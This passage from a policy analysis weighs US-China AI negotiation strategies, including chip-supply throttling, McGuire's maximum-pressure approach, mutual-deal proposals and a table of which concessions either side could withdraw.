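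Carrying out the threat to throttle supplies could be dangerous. In the first worked example, the laggard attacks if it expects its chance of winning a war to fall below about 0.43. Suppose China now expects 0.45, and throttling would reduce this to 0.35. Waiting would then be worth 3.25 to China and fighting 4, so throttling would give China the reason to attack that a deal was supposed to remove. If China agrees first and both countries slow down, its chance of winning stays near 0.45 without any throttling. A government could make throttling less dangerous by tightening supplies gradually and saying exactly what would end the restrictions.

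China would also have to believe the United States when it promised to stop. The United States has already restricted rented compute, so part of the threat is now in force, and the United States can bargain with that part by offering to lift it. Scissors and Wong want Congress to act on the loopholes. If Congress writes the controls into law, China will have more reason to expect them to last, but a president will find it harder to trade them away.

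### The case for talks with maximum pressure

McGuire also wants to use pressure, but he would keep export controls out of the negotiations. He recommends holding talks only on AI safety and tightening the controls enough to widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that China currently has no reason to accept limits, because it thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating.

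He partly cites the Biden administration's AI talks with China in 2024, where the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also says that military strategists in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. Chinese leaders have had no scare comparable to the Cuban missile crisis. American and Soviet leaders began to make real agreements only after that crisis, when they set up a hotline and partly banned nuclear tests in 1963.

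McGuire prefers to make China so worried about American AI that even modest limits on it would seem worth having. He rejects letting China catch up, because the United States would have to trust it to keep its word and not use its new AI against the United States. He also rejects waiting for an AI disaster to change Beijing's mind, since that would mean accepting the disaster.

This is a reasonable account of why China might sign, but it is weaker on what China might do before then besides negotiate. McGuire says AI's hacking abilities double every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead is a fourfold advantage, an 18-month lead about 23-fold and a 24-month lead 64-fold. A Chinese government that saw the United States pull ahead this quickly, and considered American AI a profound threat to its security, would meet several of the conditions that RAND associates with preventive attack.

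He also worries about whether China would comply but says much less about whether the United States would. With a two-year lead, the United States would have little to fear from breaking its side of the bargain, and China would know it. Goldstein and Salib's requirement that the deal be mutual better addresses this commitment problem, because China would keep enough AI capability to respond if the United States cheated.

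The 2026 summits don't settle the argument. McGuire expected China to avoid any limit on its ability to catch up, and China has agreed to none. But the United States hasn't publicly offered to limit itself either, so nobody has tested whether China would refuse an equal deal.

Other proposals are more modest. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use the September talks to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw room for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Sharing safety research would be a small step towards the sharing discussed in earlier sections. It would help both countries avoid accidents but do little for a country that is behind and worried about its chips.

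### Which concessions could either side withdraw?

| Concession | How it could end | What the other side would keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H200 licences | The United States refuses the next licence | Chips already delivered |
| Rented American compute | The United States refuses a licence to the data centre | Models already trained there |
| Chinese open-weight models | China forbids the next release | Every published copy |
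| Chinese rare-earth exports | China holds up shipments | Minerals already delivered |
| AI talks and the incident channel | Either side stops taking part | What it has learned about the other's procedures |
| Human control of major military operations | Either side changes its orders, perhaps secretly | Nothing |

The most permanent concession is the published Chinese models, which come from the country that is behind. American chips last for years once delivered, but China has bought few H200s. The United States hasn't officially given China the weights of a frontier model or the methods for training one. The fear that a concession will give away permanent leverage therefore applies more to what China obtains through distillation and theft than to current American policy.

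For the same reason, China can't rely on much of what it gets. The United States has even briefly cut off foreign access to finished models. In July, Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, defended the curbs on access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a way to keep infrastructure safe (Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). Such curbs would give Beijing one more reason to prefer a worse chip from Huawei to a better one it could lose.

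China's concessions are no more dependable than those of the United States. In 2025 China promised to lift its controls on rare earths, but in September 2026 the White House was still working with it on shortages and hoping shipments would return to "appropriate levels". Each country can hurt the other by withholding something the other needs, which may discourage both from escalating.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they may settle the future of their tariff truce. The Commerce Department's licensing decisions will be a better indication of American policy on AI. Data centres that were already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain licences, so by mid-February the department will have to decide how much of that access to allow and whether to ask China for anything in return.
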